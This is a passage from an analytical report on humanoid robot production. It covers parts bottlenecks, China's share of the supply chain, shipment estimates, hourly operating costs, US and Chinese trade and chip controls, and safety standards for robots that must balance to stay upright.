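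Grinding is slow because it removes very little metal at a time. It is especially slow inside a nut, where only a small wheel on a thin, easily bent spindle will fit. The operator also needs experience to correct for heat and wheel wear. 中财网's *冷成形突破丝杠量产瓶颈 人形机器人降本加速* (2026) reports that good machines for grinding internal threads are scarce and take a long time to deliver. It also reports that an Optimus has 14 roller screws, worth 7,000 to 28,000 yuan in total (about $1,000 to $4,200).

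Whether the shortage of grinding machines matters depends on how many robots a company wants to build. Suppose that grinding the nut for one screw takes an hour and that a machine runs for 6,000 hours a year. Building 10,000 robots a year with 14 screws each would then require about 23 machines, while building a million a year would require about 2,300.

Manufacturers are looking for ways to avoid grinding. 中财网 describes cold forming, which presses the thread into shape and leaves little finishing work. Global Times' *Chinese scientists achieve major breakthrough in precision machining research* (2026) covers research on cutting the threads of hardened ball screws on a lathe. According to 张, the German supplier Schaeffler now stamps one type of reduction gear that others machine, but assembling a single joint still takes dozens of bolts. Designers can also avoid roller screws by using only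 rotary joints.

Analysts disagree about how many parts are hard to mass-produce. VerWey's *Physical AI* cites research that found only three such parts: roller screws, six-axis torque sensors and touch sensors. McKinsey also expects trouble with harmonic drives, precision linear guides and magnets. Its list may be longer because it considers the volumes that makers might reach by 2035.

### How much depends on China

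Motors need strong magnets to produce high torque without becoming too heavy or too hot. The strongest contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and has about 90% of the capacity for refining them and processing magnets, according to McKinsey. Exporting the magnets from China requires a licence. Elon Musk has said that a shortage of them affected production of Optimus, McKinsey reports.

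China has a smaller share of the gear market. Humanoid.guide (2026) puts its share of harmonic drives at 42%, compared with 50% for the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems. It puts China's share of the assembly of complete actuators at 55%. VerWey puts Harmonic Drive Systems' share of harmonic drives at 80%. Either the two sources define the market differently or Chinese firms have been catching up quickly. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* reports that Chinese suppliers are still working to match the precision of their foreign competitors.

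China makes almost all finished humanoids. Roland Berger estimates that the country produced about 15,000 in 2025, compared with 500 in North America and 100 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global shipments in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026).

Robots would cost much more without Chinese parts. Humanoid.guide reports that Chinese parts are 30 to 70% cheaper, so equivalent parts from elsewhere cost 1.4 to 3.3 times as much. Roland Berger finds that trade rules make critical parts two to three times as expensive.

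These ratios probably overstate the long-run cost of doing without China, because suppliers elsewhere would charge less per part for larger orders. US companies could turn to Taiwan, where Lin (2026) reports in *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* that suppliers are moving from single parts to complete actuators. But Tesla has aimed to produce its Optimus robot for $20,000, and Sun reports in *Tesla can't make Optimus robot US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say* that, according to analysts, this could be impossible without Chinese suppliers.

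### Making parts or buying them

DIGITIMES's *Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem* (2026) contrasts US companies that develop their own parts with Chinese companies that buy from local suppliers. McKinsey thinks US companies often have little choice but to develop their own, because nobody sells a suitable actuator and they can't promise a supplier large orders. A company that makes its own actuators can change the design quickly, but it has to pay for the whole production line.

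Some robot makers design their own components but also use outside suppliers. Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes but also relies on Chinese suppliers. Apptronik, a Texas company that aims to spend less than $50,000 on parts per robot, makes its own actuators but chose a design it can build with parts from existing suppliers in Texas and Mexico, according to Sacra's *Tesla Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus* and *Apollo bill of materials under $50k*.

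Revenue gives a rough idea of how cheaply Chinese companies can build humanoids. AgiBot had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most $31,000 per humanoid. Unitree had revenue of about $173 million in the same period and, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*, shipped more than 7,000. That is less than $25,000 each, even if Unitree's other products earned nothing. Unitree also made a profit of 21% of revenue in the first nine months, so it isn't simply selling at a loss.

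These amounts are far below the $60,000 it costs to make an Optimus, but local suppliers explain only part of the difference, because many Chinese humanoids are also smaller and simpler. Roland Berger projects that in 2035 the parts for a basic robot 120 to 140 centimetres tall will cost $3,900, about a third as much as those for a full-sized one. Size and simplicity alone could therefore account for most of the gap.

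### How many robots companies have built

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots have shipped. Many estimates rely on what the makers report, and analysts may also disagree about whether to count some robots, such as those on wheels.

| Period | Lowest count | Counterpoint Research | Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 19,100 | over 22,000 | over 30,000 |

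The figures for 2025 come from TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and the Chinese trade site CNMRA. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares the three counts for 2026. In both periods the highest count is about 1.5 times the lowest, a difference too small to cast doubt on the growth. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that another 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, bringing Counterpoint's total for the year to more than 38,000.

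The counts differ more for individual companies.

| Maker | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 | Planned or claimed capacity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 5,200 | 9,700 | no figure |
| Unitree | 4,200 to over 5,000 | over 7,000 | no figure |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 | no figure | no figure |
| Leju | 150–500, or over 2,000 | no figure | 10,000 |
| Tesla | 150–500, or nearly 800 | no figure | 1 million |
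| Agility Robotics | 150–500 | no figure | over 10,000 |
| Figure | 150–500 | no figure | no figure |

The ranges of 150 to 500 come from Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. The higher figure for Tesla is calculated from its share of nearly 5% of Counterpoint's total, as reported by Robotics and Automation News (2026). The industry alliance's count for Leju is at least four times the other count, so figures for a single company deserve little trust unless several sources agree.

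Tesla is furthest from meeting its plans. In October 2026 it announced that production had started on its high-volume line in California, and it is preparing a second line in Texas with a long-term capacity of 10 million robots a year (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). *Economics of humanoid robot production*, a blog by the robot seller Robozaps, puts Tesla's 2026 target at 50,000 to 100,000 robots. Tesla doesn't publish its output, but it will almost certainly miss a target of that size because the California line was still at an early stage in October.

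*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on a call with investors in October, Musk gave several reasons for the slow start. The AI needs more work, parts of the design are still changing, and the robot mustn't wear out after a month. A Tesla engineer said the hands and custom gears were the hardest hardware. Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, and expects to deliver the first ones to other companies around the end of 2027.

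*Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Musk also said Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that production can go only as fast as the slowest part arrives. Even very reliable suppliers can delay a product with that many parts. If each part independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being late, 63% of robots will have at least one late part.

Most of Tesla's reasons concern unfinished part designs rather than a shortage of parts. More grinding machines wouldn't help with a gear whose shape may still change. Unfinished designs can also cause shortages later, because suppliers are reluctant to buy tools for a part that may soon be obsolete. Roland Berger expects humanoid designs to settle around 2028 or 2029 and supply chains to mature only after that.

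### Missing parts or missing customers

A company may build few robots because it can't get parts or because it has few customers. If parts are scarce, their prices and delivery times should rise, and missing parts should hold up assembly. If there are too few customers, prices should fall, and both assembly lines and parts factories should have spare capacity.

Much of the evidence points to a shortage of customers. Suppliers supported a nearly fourfold rise in shipments within a year. Roland Berger reports that actuator costs have been falling, by up to 50%. *TBI Motion taps humanoid robot demand with small-batch shipments* (Liao, 2026) describes a Taiwanese screw maker that ships humanoid parts in small batches in a market with intense price pressure. Agility's factory can build more than 10,000 robots a year at its peak, but the company shipped at most 500 in 2025.

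Other evidence points to a shortage of parts. Roland Berger found that long delivery times for harmonic drives and high-torque motors cause bottlenecks even in pilot projects. The evidenceengineering blog's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* argues that actuators, gearboxes and magnets limit Leju's new line in Foshan, which can assemble a humanoid every 30 minutes. At that speed, the line could assemble 10,000 robots in a year by running about 14 hours a day, so assembly is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

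Long delivery times don't prove that factories are full. A supplier that makes a special gear only to order may need months to deliver it even if its machines are idle for half the year. Rising delivery times would be better evidence, but the reports describe them only as long. Growing sales are ambiguous too. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Apex Dynamics had double-digit profit growth in the first half of 2026, led by planetary gears. That growth could have come from selling more gears or from charging more for them.

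Some suppliers may have spare capacity because demand from other industries is weak. Liao (2026) reports in *Robots spur transmission makers to target customized niches* that demand for Taiwanese transmission parts has risen despite a long slump in machine tools, which use many of the same screws and guides. Robot makers could lose access to that capacity if the slump ends, since suppliers would, VerWey expects, serve their larger customers in other industries first.

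The two shortages also reinforce each other. McKinsey describes suppliers that won't build special production lines because they have too few orders, while robots stay too expensive to attract more. A large guaranteed order could help end this, but only if the robots work well enough for customers to want more. Only 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. That is about 4,000 robots. More than 60% of all the humanoids shipped went to entertainment, research and data collection.

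Parts therefore don't seem to be the main limit on the number of humanoids today, at least in China. They matter more to US companies that avoid Chinese suppliers, and they would probably become the main limit if makers tried to build a million robots in the next year or two. Better data on prices and delivery times could strengthen this conclusion. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published VerWey's primer, told a US government inquiry into robot imports that estimating demand for robots and their parts is nearly impossible, because good data are scarce and robots have no standard parts list.

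### What an hour of robot work costs

Cheaper parts attract customers only if they make the robot's work much cheaper. The cost of an hour's work is

C = P / (LH) + U / H + wnm / 60

where P is the purchase price, L the robot's lifetime in years, H the hours it works per year and U the yearly cost of upkeep. The last term is the cost of human help, with w the helper's hourly wage, n the number of interventions per hour and m the minutes each one takes.

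This example assumes a robot that costs $60,000, the most that Sacra thinks a factory humanoid can cost and still pay for itself. It lasts three years and works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year. Roland Berger reports that advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use, so upkeep includes a new pair every year for $10,000. A helper earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each intervention. In the first column, the robot needs help every four minutes, the same rate as with the best open model in the PhAIL benchmark.

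| Cost per hour | Help every four minutes | Help once an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Upkeep | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Human help | $15.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $22.50 | $8.50 |
| Total at half the price | $20.00 | $6.00 |
| Total with half the interventions | $15.00 | $8.00 |
| Total with hands that last twice as long | $21.25 | $7.25 |

If the robot needs help every four minutes, halving the interventions saves three times as much as halving the price. If it needs help only once an hour, halving the interventions saves a fifth as much as halving the price, and less than making the robot's hands last longer. Halving the interventions and halving the price save the same amount when the robot needs ten minutes of help per hour. If the robot works only one shift, its purchase price is spread over half as many hours, and that figure rises to 20 minutes.

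The calculation assumes that helpers can do other work between interventions, such as looking after another robot. If each robot needs a person beside it all day, halving the interventions saves nothing until that person can leave.

Speed also affects cost. At half a person's speed, the robot takes two hours to do an hour of human work. That work would cost $45 if the robot needed frequent help, compared with $30 for a human worker, but only $17 if it rarely needed help. Roland Berger projects that humanoids will eventually cost about $2 an hour to operate. At a wage of $30 an hour, four minutes of human help per hour would alone cost $2, so the projection depends on robots being very reliable as well as cheap.

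## Export controls, import bans and safety rules

Companies can make robots cheaper and more reliable only gradually, but a government can raise a robot's price or keep it off the market overnight. Each change in the law is a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't arrange but can study as if they had. They need to find out what changed, when, whom it affected, and what then happened to output, prices or release dates. The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the change, usually by looking at similar robots that it didn't affect.

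Most of the changes are too recent for this. Only one had been in force for more than a year by early December 2026.

| Measure | Start | Time in force by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese export licences for magnets | April 4, 2025 | 20 months |
| US ban on new foreign mobile robots | July 28, 2026 | four months |
| Chinese controls on AI technologies | proposed October 16, 2026 | still a draft |
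| US proclamation on robot imports | October 28, 2026 | five weeks, with no tariffs |
| US rule on remote access to chips | November 19, 2026 | 16 days |
| EU Machinery Regulation | due January 20, 2027 | none |

### China's licences for magnets

In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium but not neodymium. Makers of powerful motors often add dysprosium or terbium to neodymium magnets to help them keep their strength when hot.

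To get a licence, a Chinese exporter has to tell the Ministry of Commerce who will use the magnets and for what. The ministry can take up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. Nobody held a licence when the controls took effect, so a gap in deliveries was almost certain.

On April 22, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the licences had affected production of Optimus. He said China wanted an assurance that the magnets would not go into weapons. China's total exports of rare-earth magnets fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May, roughly a quarter of the amount a year earlier, according to its customs figures. They recovered to about 3,190 tonnes in June, 5,580 in July and 6,150 in August, the most since January.

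The worst of the shortage therefore lasted two or three months. Tesla hasn't said when its magnets arrived, so nobody outside the company knows how long the wait delayed Optimus. Tesla's obstacle was getting permission, which a government can give to one company and refuse to another. China was exporting far more magnets than Tesla needed. If a humanoid needs 3 kilograms of magnets, the 5,000 robots Tesla hoped to build in 2025 would have needed 15 tonnes, about 1% of what China exported even in May.

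Tesla would probably have built few robots in 2025 even without the licence requirement. A year and a half later, Musk and his engineers blamed the slow start mainly on unfinished AI, hands and gears. Comparing Tesla with other companies doesn't reveal much about the requirement's effect. Figure and Agility also shipped few humanoids that year, but they needed magnets too. Chinese makers didn't need an export licence and shipped far more, but they also had cheaper parts and often made simpler robots.

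In October 2025, China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It suspended them for a year in November as part of a truce with the US, but kept the licence requirements from April. Even while suspended, the broader controls may lead companies to pay for magnet factories elsewhere or to design motors that need fewer rare earths.

Reports from March 2026 that China treats whole robot actuators as dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) remain unconfirmed. The April 2025 licences cover magnets but generally not finished motors containing them, so a foreign robot maker can buy the motor instead. Requiring a licence for actuators would make this workaround harder.

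### Chips for training and chips for robots

The US restricts China's access to the chips used to train AI models. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says its November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around these restrictions by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

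"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 reach about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so each chip has about 15,800 units, and about 760 of them reach the limit.

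Robot models need so little training that 760 chips go a long way. The time needed is

t = C / (n · s · u)

where C is the number of operations, n the number of chips, s the peak speed of each and u the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. The table assumes that u is 40% and uses Epoch AI's estimates for August 2025.

| Training | Operations | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effort specific to robotics | 10²³ | 4 days |
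| Trend for the largest manipulation models, including the language or image models they build on | 2 × 10²⁴ | 11 weeks |
| Trend for the largest AI models of any kind | 2 × 10²⁶ | 21 years |

The real limit is somewhat tighter, because a data centre's Chinese customers share the 760 chips and the rule counts linked data centres as one. Robot models have also grown since August 2025. Still, a Chinese company could probably train a specialized robot model within the limit, but it could not train a leading general model. The rule will therefore matter much more if general models become the best way to control robots, as some tests in late 2026 suggest they might.

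Chinese companies can also get some chips legally. Since January 15, 2026, US officials have reviewed exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of refusing them almost automatically, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must meet strict conditions, such as testing in the US. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that sending advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations abroad still requires a licence.

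The chips that robots carry are less restricted. By the same measure, Nvidia's Jetson Thor has about 4,100 units, below the 4,800 at which controls on chips not meant for data centres began when it went on sale in 2025. The RTX 4090 graphics card has about 5,300 and falls under the controls. A Chinese robot can carry a Thor, but its maker can't freely import the faster card to run the robot's model on a nearby computer. Very large robot models such as DreamZero need data-centre chips to respond in time, so the controls could affect robots that depend on these models.

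It is too early to see any effect of the new rule, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The older controls, from October 2022, did not stop Chinese companies from making almost all of the world's humanoids. That suggests access to chips hasn't limited how many robots they make, but it doesn't show how good Chinese controllers would be if their developers had more chips.

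### The US ban on new foreign robots

Most electronic devices emit radio waves, so nobody may import or sell a new model in the US until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorizes it. On July 28, 2026, the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, and equipment on this list can't get authorization. The commission acted on the instructions of a group of security agencies that the White House convened.

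The FCC's ban covers many more machines than the humanoids and robot dogs described in news reports such as CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, the definition also includes other autonomous mobile robots. Alden, in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, lists warehouse robots, arms on mobile bases, delivery robots, autonomous forklifts and robot vacuum cleaners. Alden works for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and supports the ban.

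The exemptions are also broad.

| Robot | Status |
|---|---|
| Robot that someone has already bought | allowed |
| Model authorized before the ban | allowed if the hardware stays the same |
| Fixed industrial or medical arm | outside the ban |
| Robot for the federal government | outside the ban |
| New foreign model for research or testing | up to 4,000 units per model |
| New foreign model for general sale | only with approval from the Department of War |

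The FCC (2026) confirms in a fact sheet that shops can keep importing and selling older models. One of these is Unitree's G1, which Alden calls the dominant humanoid for research. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that makers may update the older models' software until January 1, 2029.

The exemption for sales to the government seems odd for a security measure, and Congress may narrow it. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying Chinese humanoids, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

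A new foreign model can enter the general market only with the Department of War's approval, and companies must apply by January 1, 2028, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says applicants must also commit to a plan to move production to the US.

The same alert reports the first robot waiver, which allows hardware changes to an older model. It is apparently the one in Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). The commission gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting chip production for its customers. A ban on new models can also affect old ones, because a maker that replaces a discontinued sensor or strengthens a weak joint may turn an authorized robot into a forbidden one.

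### Who has to change their plans

The ban depends on where a robot is made, not on the maker's nationality, so it can cover robots that an American company builds abroad and might not cover those a Chinese company builds in Ohio. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reports that a robot assembled in the US avoids the ban only if more than 65% of its parts by cost are also American, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Lawyers disagree about whether an exception for ordinary commercial products applies, and Alden wants the FCC to confirm that it doesn't.

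American humanoid makers could struggle to meet this requirement. Actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a robot with only imported actuators fails it even if all its other parts are American.

The extra cost depends on how expensive American parts are. Suppose a robot has $50,000 of Chinese parts, and an American replacement for any of them costs k times as much. If the maker replaces a share x of the parts, measured by their original cost, the American share of the new total is

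kx / (1 − x + kx)

If k is 2, this reaches 65% when x is about 48%, and the parts then cost about $74,000 in total. To reach 75%, the maker has to replace 60% of the parts, which raises the total to $80,000.

An extra $24,000 is a lot for a buyer but may not prevent a purchase. Over three years of two-shift work, it adds $2 to the hourly cost of a robot. That is small compared with the $15 an hour that human help costs when a robot needs it every four minutes, but it is a large increase on the $8.50 total hourly cost of a robot that rarely needs help. The ban will therefore affect robot use more as robots improve.

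Laboratories face less risk for now because a company or university can import up to 4,000 robots of each new model for research, testing or product development, far more than any experiment in manipulation has used. The FCC has proposed cutting this limit to 40. That would still be enough for most academic work, but not for a fleet of mobile robots as large as the 96 two-armed robots that practised together in one study.

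Alden argues that the ban hardly affects research and that it creates demand for an "American Unitree". These arguments weaken each other, because Alden also says most American buyers of foreign humanoids are researchers. If researchers can keep buying them, an American rival gains few customers. The proposed limit of 40 would help such a rival more, but it would do so by making research more expensive.

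### Security, industry and what has happened so far

The security agencies justified the ban by saying that foreign robots could spy on people or be controlled remotely by an attacker, and that relying on them could leave the US without its own supply. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted by The Robot Report, says researchers found a hidden way into Unitree robots and later discovered that some models were sending data to China without their owners' knowledge. Alden points out that keeping the data on American servers would not stop someone from switching a robot off or taking control of it. But the G1 remains on sale, and the ban does little about robots with such flaws that Americans already own or can still buy.

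Officials also want production to return to the US, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ban new Chinese robots and inverters* (2026). The Chinese government accuses the US of using security as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies, according to RTHK's *China hits back at US import ban on humanoid robots* (2026). Each account could explain part of the motive. A ban that covers robots made in Japan or Germany looks more like industrial policy than one limited to China would.

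So far there is no sign that the ban has slowed the industry. Worldwide shipments of humanoids rose from an average of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half of 2026 to about 16,000 in the third quarter. But this is weak evidence, because the US is only one market and older models are still on sale. Chen (2026), in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, reports that the industry is concerned about future products rather than present ones.

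The clearest evidence of the ban's effect would be new models that go on sale in Europe and Asia but not in the US. Fixed arms, which the ban does not cover, could serve as a comparison. If American laboratories kept buying new foreign arms but kept using old humanoids, and their work on humanoids fell behind, the ban would be a likely cause. Any such gap will take at least a year to appear, since the models now on sale are still recent.

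The rules may also change before then. The FCC put foreign drones on the same list in December 2025 and had added several exceptions by July, including one for toys. But it has also proposed stopping imports of some drones it had already authorized, as Pillsbury notes. If the FCC did the same with robots, the exemption for older models would end and laboratories could no longer import the G1.

### Talks instead of tariffs

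Fixed robot arms may face a different restriction. On September 2, 2025, BIS opened an investigation into imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts. President Trump announced the result in a proclamation on October 28, 2026. *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026) declares these imports a threat to national security but sets no tariffs.

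The commerce secretary and the US trade representative have to negotiate with trading partners over robot imports and report back within 180 days, by late April 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that the president may impose tariffs, quotas or fees if the talks fail, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American factories.

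A 25% tariff would add $15,000 to the cost of a finished $60,000 robot, or $1.25 per hour of work if the robot worked two shifts a day for three years. A tariff on manufacturing machinery could do more damage in the long run. American companies that want to make precision gears and screws need grinding machines, many of them foreign, so a tariff on these machines would raise the cost of replacing Chinese parts and work against the government's demand for American ones.

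The investigation itself may have led companies to buy robots early to avoid a possible tariff. Stan cites the International Federation of Robotics, which counted almost 38,500 industrial robots installed in the US in 2025, 12% more than in 2024. But the investigation began only in September, and the increase could have many other causes. The figure does show that purchases didn't collapse in the first few months of the tariff threat.

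### China's draft controls on AI technology

China may restrict exports of robot software too. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public.

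These are controls on technology, so they don't directly restrict exports of robot bodies or motors. But if the final list includes robot models, a humanoid that runs its model on its own computer could need a licence, because exporting the robot also exports the model. The same robot might not need one if the model stayed on a server in China and sent it commands. Foreign buyers worried about security would prefer the model to run on the robot.

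The draft would probably have little effect today. Many Chinese robots go to laboratories that install their own controllers, and the exemption for public technology covers models that anyone can download. The draft would matter more if Chinese companies developed the best robot models and stopped publishing them.

### Subsidies and state data centres

Governments also try to speed up robotics. In March 2025, China's government named embodied AI as a priority in its annual work report and announced a state venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for advanced technologies in general. Chinese cities also provide funding, cheap premises and orders for robots.

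State-backed data-collection centres address the data shortage directly. A humanoid innovation centre in Shanghai, set up by the national and city governments, opened one of the first in January 2025 with more than 100 robots of different makes. Recording for eight hours on 250 days a year, 100 robots would produce 200,000 hours of data annually. At $35 per hour of teleoperation, that would cost about $7 million, which is little for a government. But even 100 such centres would need five years to collect the 100 million hours that Yao considers necessary.

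The mix of robots could make the recordings more varied, but this helps only if developers can convert them to a common format. A centre paid by the hour also has a reason to record easy tasks repeatedly. Paying for results, such as a model's measured improvement on tasks the centre didn't record, would be better but much harder to organize.

Subsidies make sense for recordings that a company publishes, because these also help its competitors, the kind of spillover that Hausmann and colleagues describe. The argument doesn't apply to recordings that a company keeps secret, or to another humanoid that resembles existing ones. In November 2025, China's planning agency warned that many of the country's more than 150 humanoid makers had similar products.

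It is hard to tell how much the subsidies have achieved. Chinese cities with strong electronics industries are likely to have both more robot companies and more money to give them, so comparing them with other cities would exaggerate the subsidies' effect. Shipments aren't a reliable measure either, because they include the robots that state centres buy.

American support relies more on tax breaks and protection from competition. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment, including robots, from their taxable profit in the year they buy it. This brings the tax saving forward without increasing it. At a tax rate of 21%, a company that buys a $60,000 robot saves $12,600 either way, but getting that at once instead of over five years is worth roughly $1,700 at 8% interest, or 3% of the price. That is unlikely to persuade anyone to buy a robot that doesn't work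 well, and is small compared with what the rule on American parts could add to the price.

### Safety rules for robots that balance

Unlike the other measures, safety rules mainly affect where a robot may work. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was written for machines that can stop safely. If a person gets too close to an ordinary arm, a safety circuit cuts the power and brakes hold the joints. Cutting the power can be the most dangerous response for a humanoid, because it needs power to stay upright.

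The International Organization for Standardization began work in 2025 on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep moving to stay upright. Such standards usually take about three years to develop. Companies can test humanoids in factories without this standard, but they have to persuade each customer, insurer and safety inspector that the robots are safe.

For contact between robots and people at work, the limit for steady force on the chest is about 140 newtons, or twice that for a brief impact. A 60-kilogram humanoid that falls against a person and comes to rest over 5 centimetres pushes with an average force of more than 9,000 newtons, over 30 times the limit for a brief impact. Soft covers can spread the force and lengthen the stopping distance, but not enough to make up the difference.

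The usual alternative is to keep people far enough away. A simplified version of the standard calculation is

S = vt + d

where S is the safe distance, v a person's walking speed, t the time the robot needs to stop and d the distance it can cover in that time. Standards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. An arm that stops within half a second and moves 30 centimetres needs a distance of 1.1 metres. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall takes about a second to fall and can land up to 1.7 metres away, so it needs 3.3 metres. A robot that needs this much room can't work next to a person on an assembly line.

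A maker would find it hard to prove that its humanoid very rarely falls. Safety functions on industrial robots typically must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/T rule, showing this by experiment takes 3 million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 96 robots running day and night would need about three and a half years, and the test would have to start again after any major change to the software.

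Engineers avoid such tests by building safety circuits from simple duplicated parts and calculating how often both copies fail together. Nobody can do this calculation for a neural network with billions of parameters. On a fixed arm or a wheeled robot, the learned controller can stay outside the safety system, because the circuit stops the machine whatever the controller does. On a legged robot, the program that keeps the robot upright is part of the safety system.

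From January 20, 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess certain machines whose safety functions depend on "self-evolving" machine learning. A company can avoid this assessment by keeping its learned software separate from the safety functions. It is less clear whether a balance controller counts as self-evolving if it stopped learning before the robot went on sale. A controller that is updated based on the robots' own practice seems more likely to count, and such updates have been one of the best ways to improve controllers.

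In factories today, safety rules mostly increase the output lost to unreliable robots. Suppose ten robots share a fenced area, and all of them stop whenever a person enters. If each robot needs two minutes of help every hour, someone is inside for 20 minutes of every hour, and the area loses a third of its output. If each robot needs two minutes of help every ten hours, the loss falls to about 3%. Better controllers therefore prevent most of this loss for jobs that a robot can do alone.

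Once a humanoid can do most of the work on an ordinary assembly line, factories will want it to work among people instead of behind a fence. There is no accepted way to prove that it won't fall on them, which could delay its use by years. Wheeled robots with a low centre of mass will probably get permission much sooner. Private homes have no safety inspectors, so companies may be able to sell humanoids to families before they can put them next to factory workers, even though a child is easier to injure and less likely to stay 3.3 metres away.

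## What working robots show

A robot that is allowed to work in a factory, warehouse or home must still be worth its cost. Whether it is depends partly on how expensive its failures are. Every failed attempt in an experiment usually counts the same, but at work a jam can stop a whole conveyor line, while a dropped parcel takes somebody a minute to deal with.

Suppose a sorting robot drops three parcels an hour, and a worker paid $30 an hour spends a minute picking up each one. The drops cost $1.50 per hour of operation. The robot also causes a jam once every 20 hours, which stops a line worth $500 an hour for ten minutes. Jams are 60 times rarer than drops but cost about $4.20 per hour of operation. The company should therefore fix the jams first, although a researcher who measured only the success rate would work on the drops.

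Working robots also face conditions that few experiments include, such as months of wear and packaging that changes without notice. But they are a biased sample, because companies use robots where they already do well and publish successes more readily than failures. The successes can also be brief. A robot trained with a method called RL-100 ran a juice stand in a shopping centre for about seven hours without a failure, which by the 3/T rule is compatible with one failure every 2.3 hours on average.

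This bias is informative in one way, because if almost all working robots have jobs that require little of some ability, robots probably lack that ability.

### Epoch AI's assessment of 14 tasks

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report Epoch AI published in February, compares what robots can do in industry, households and navigation. It defines 14 tasks, most of them strictly. For furniture assembly, for example, the robot must build a model it did not train on and take at most four times as long as an average person. Rivière and Denain collected the public evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, interviewed roboticists, and placed each task at one of five stages.

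| Stage | Meaning | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | robots have shown only fragments of the task | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | sorting packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
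| Pilot deployment | robots do real work in a few places or with a narrow scope | moving a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | robots do the task commercially and with proven economic value | picking and placing varied items, inspecting things underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached real use, compared with only one of the 11 handling tasks. Navigation requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Hardware still limits navigation, though, because the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery.

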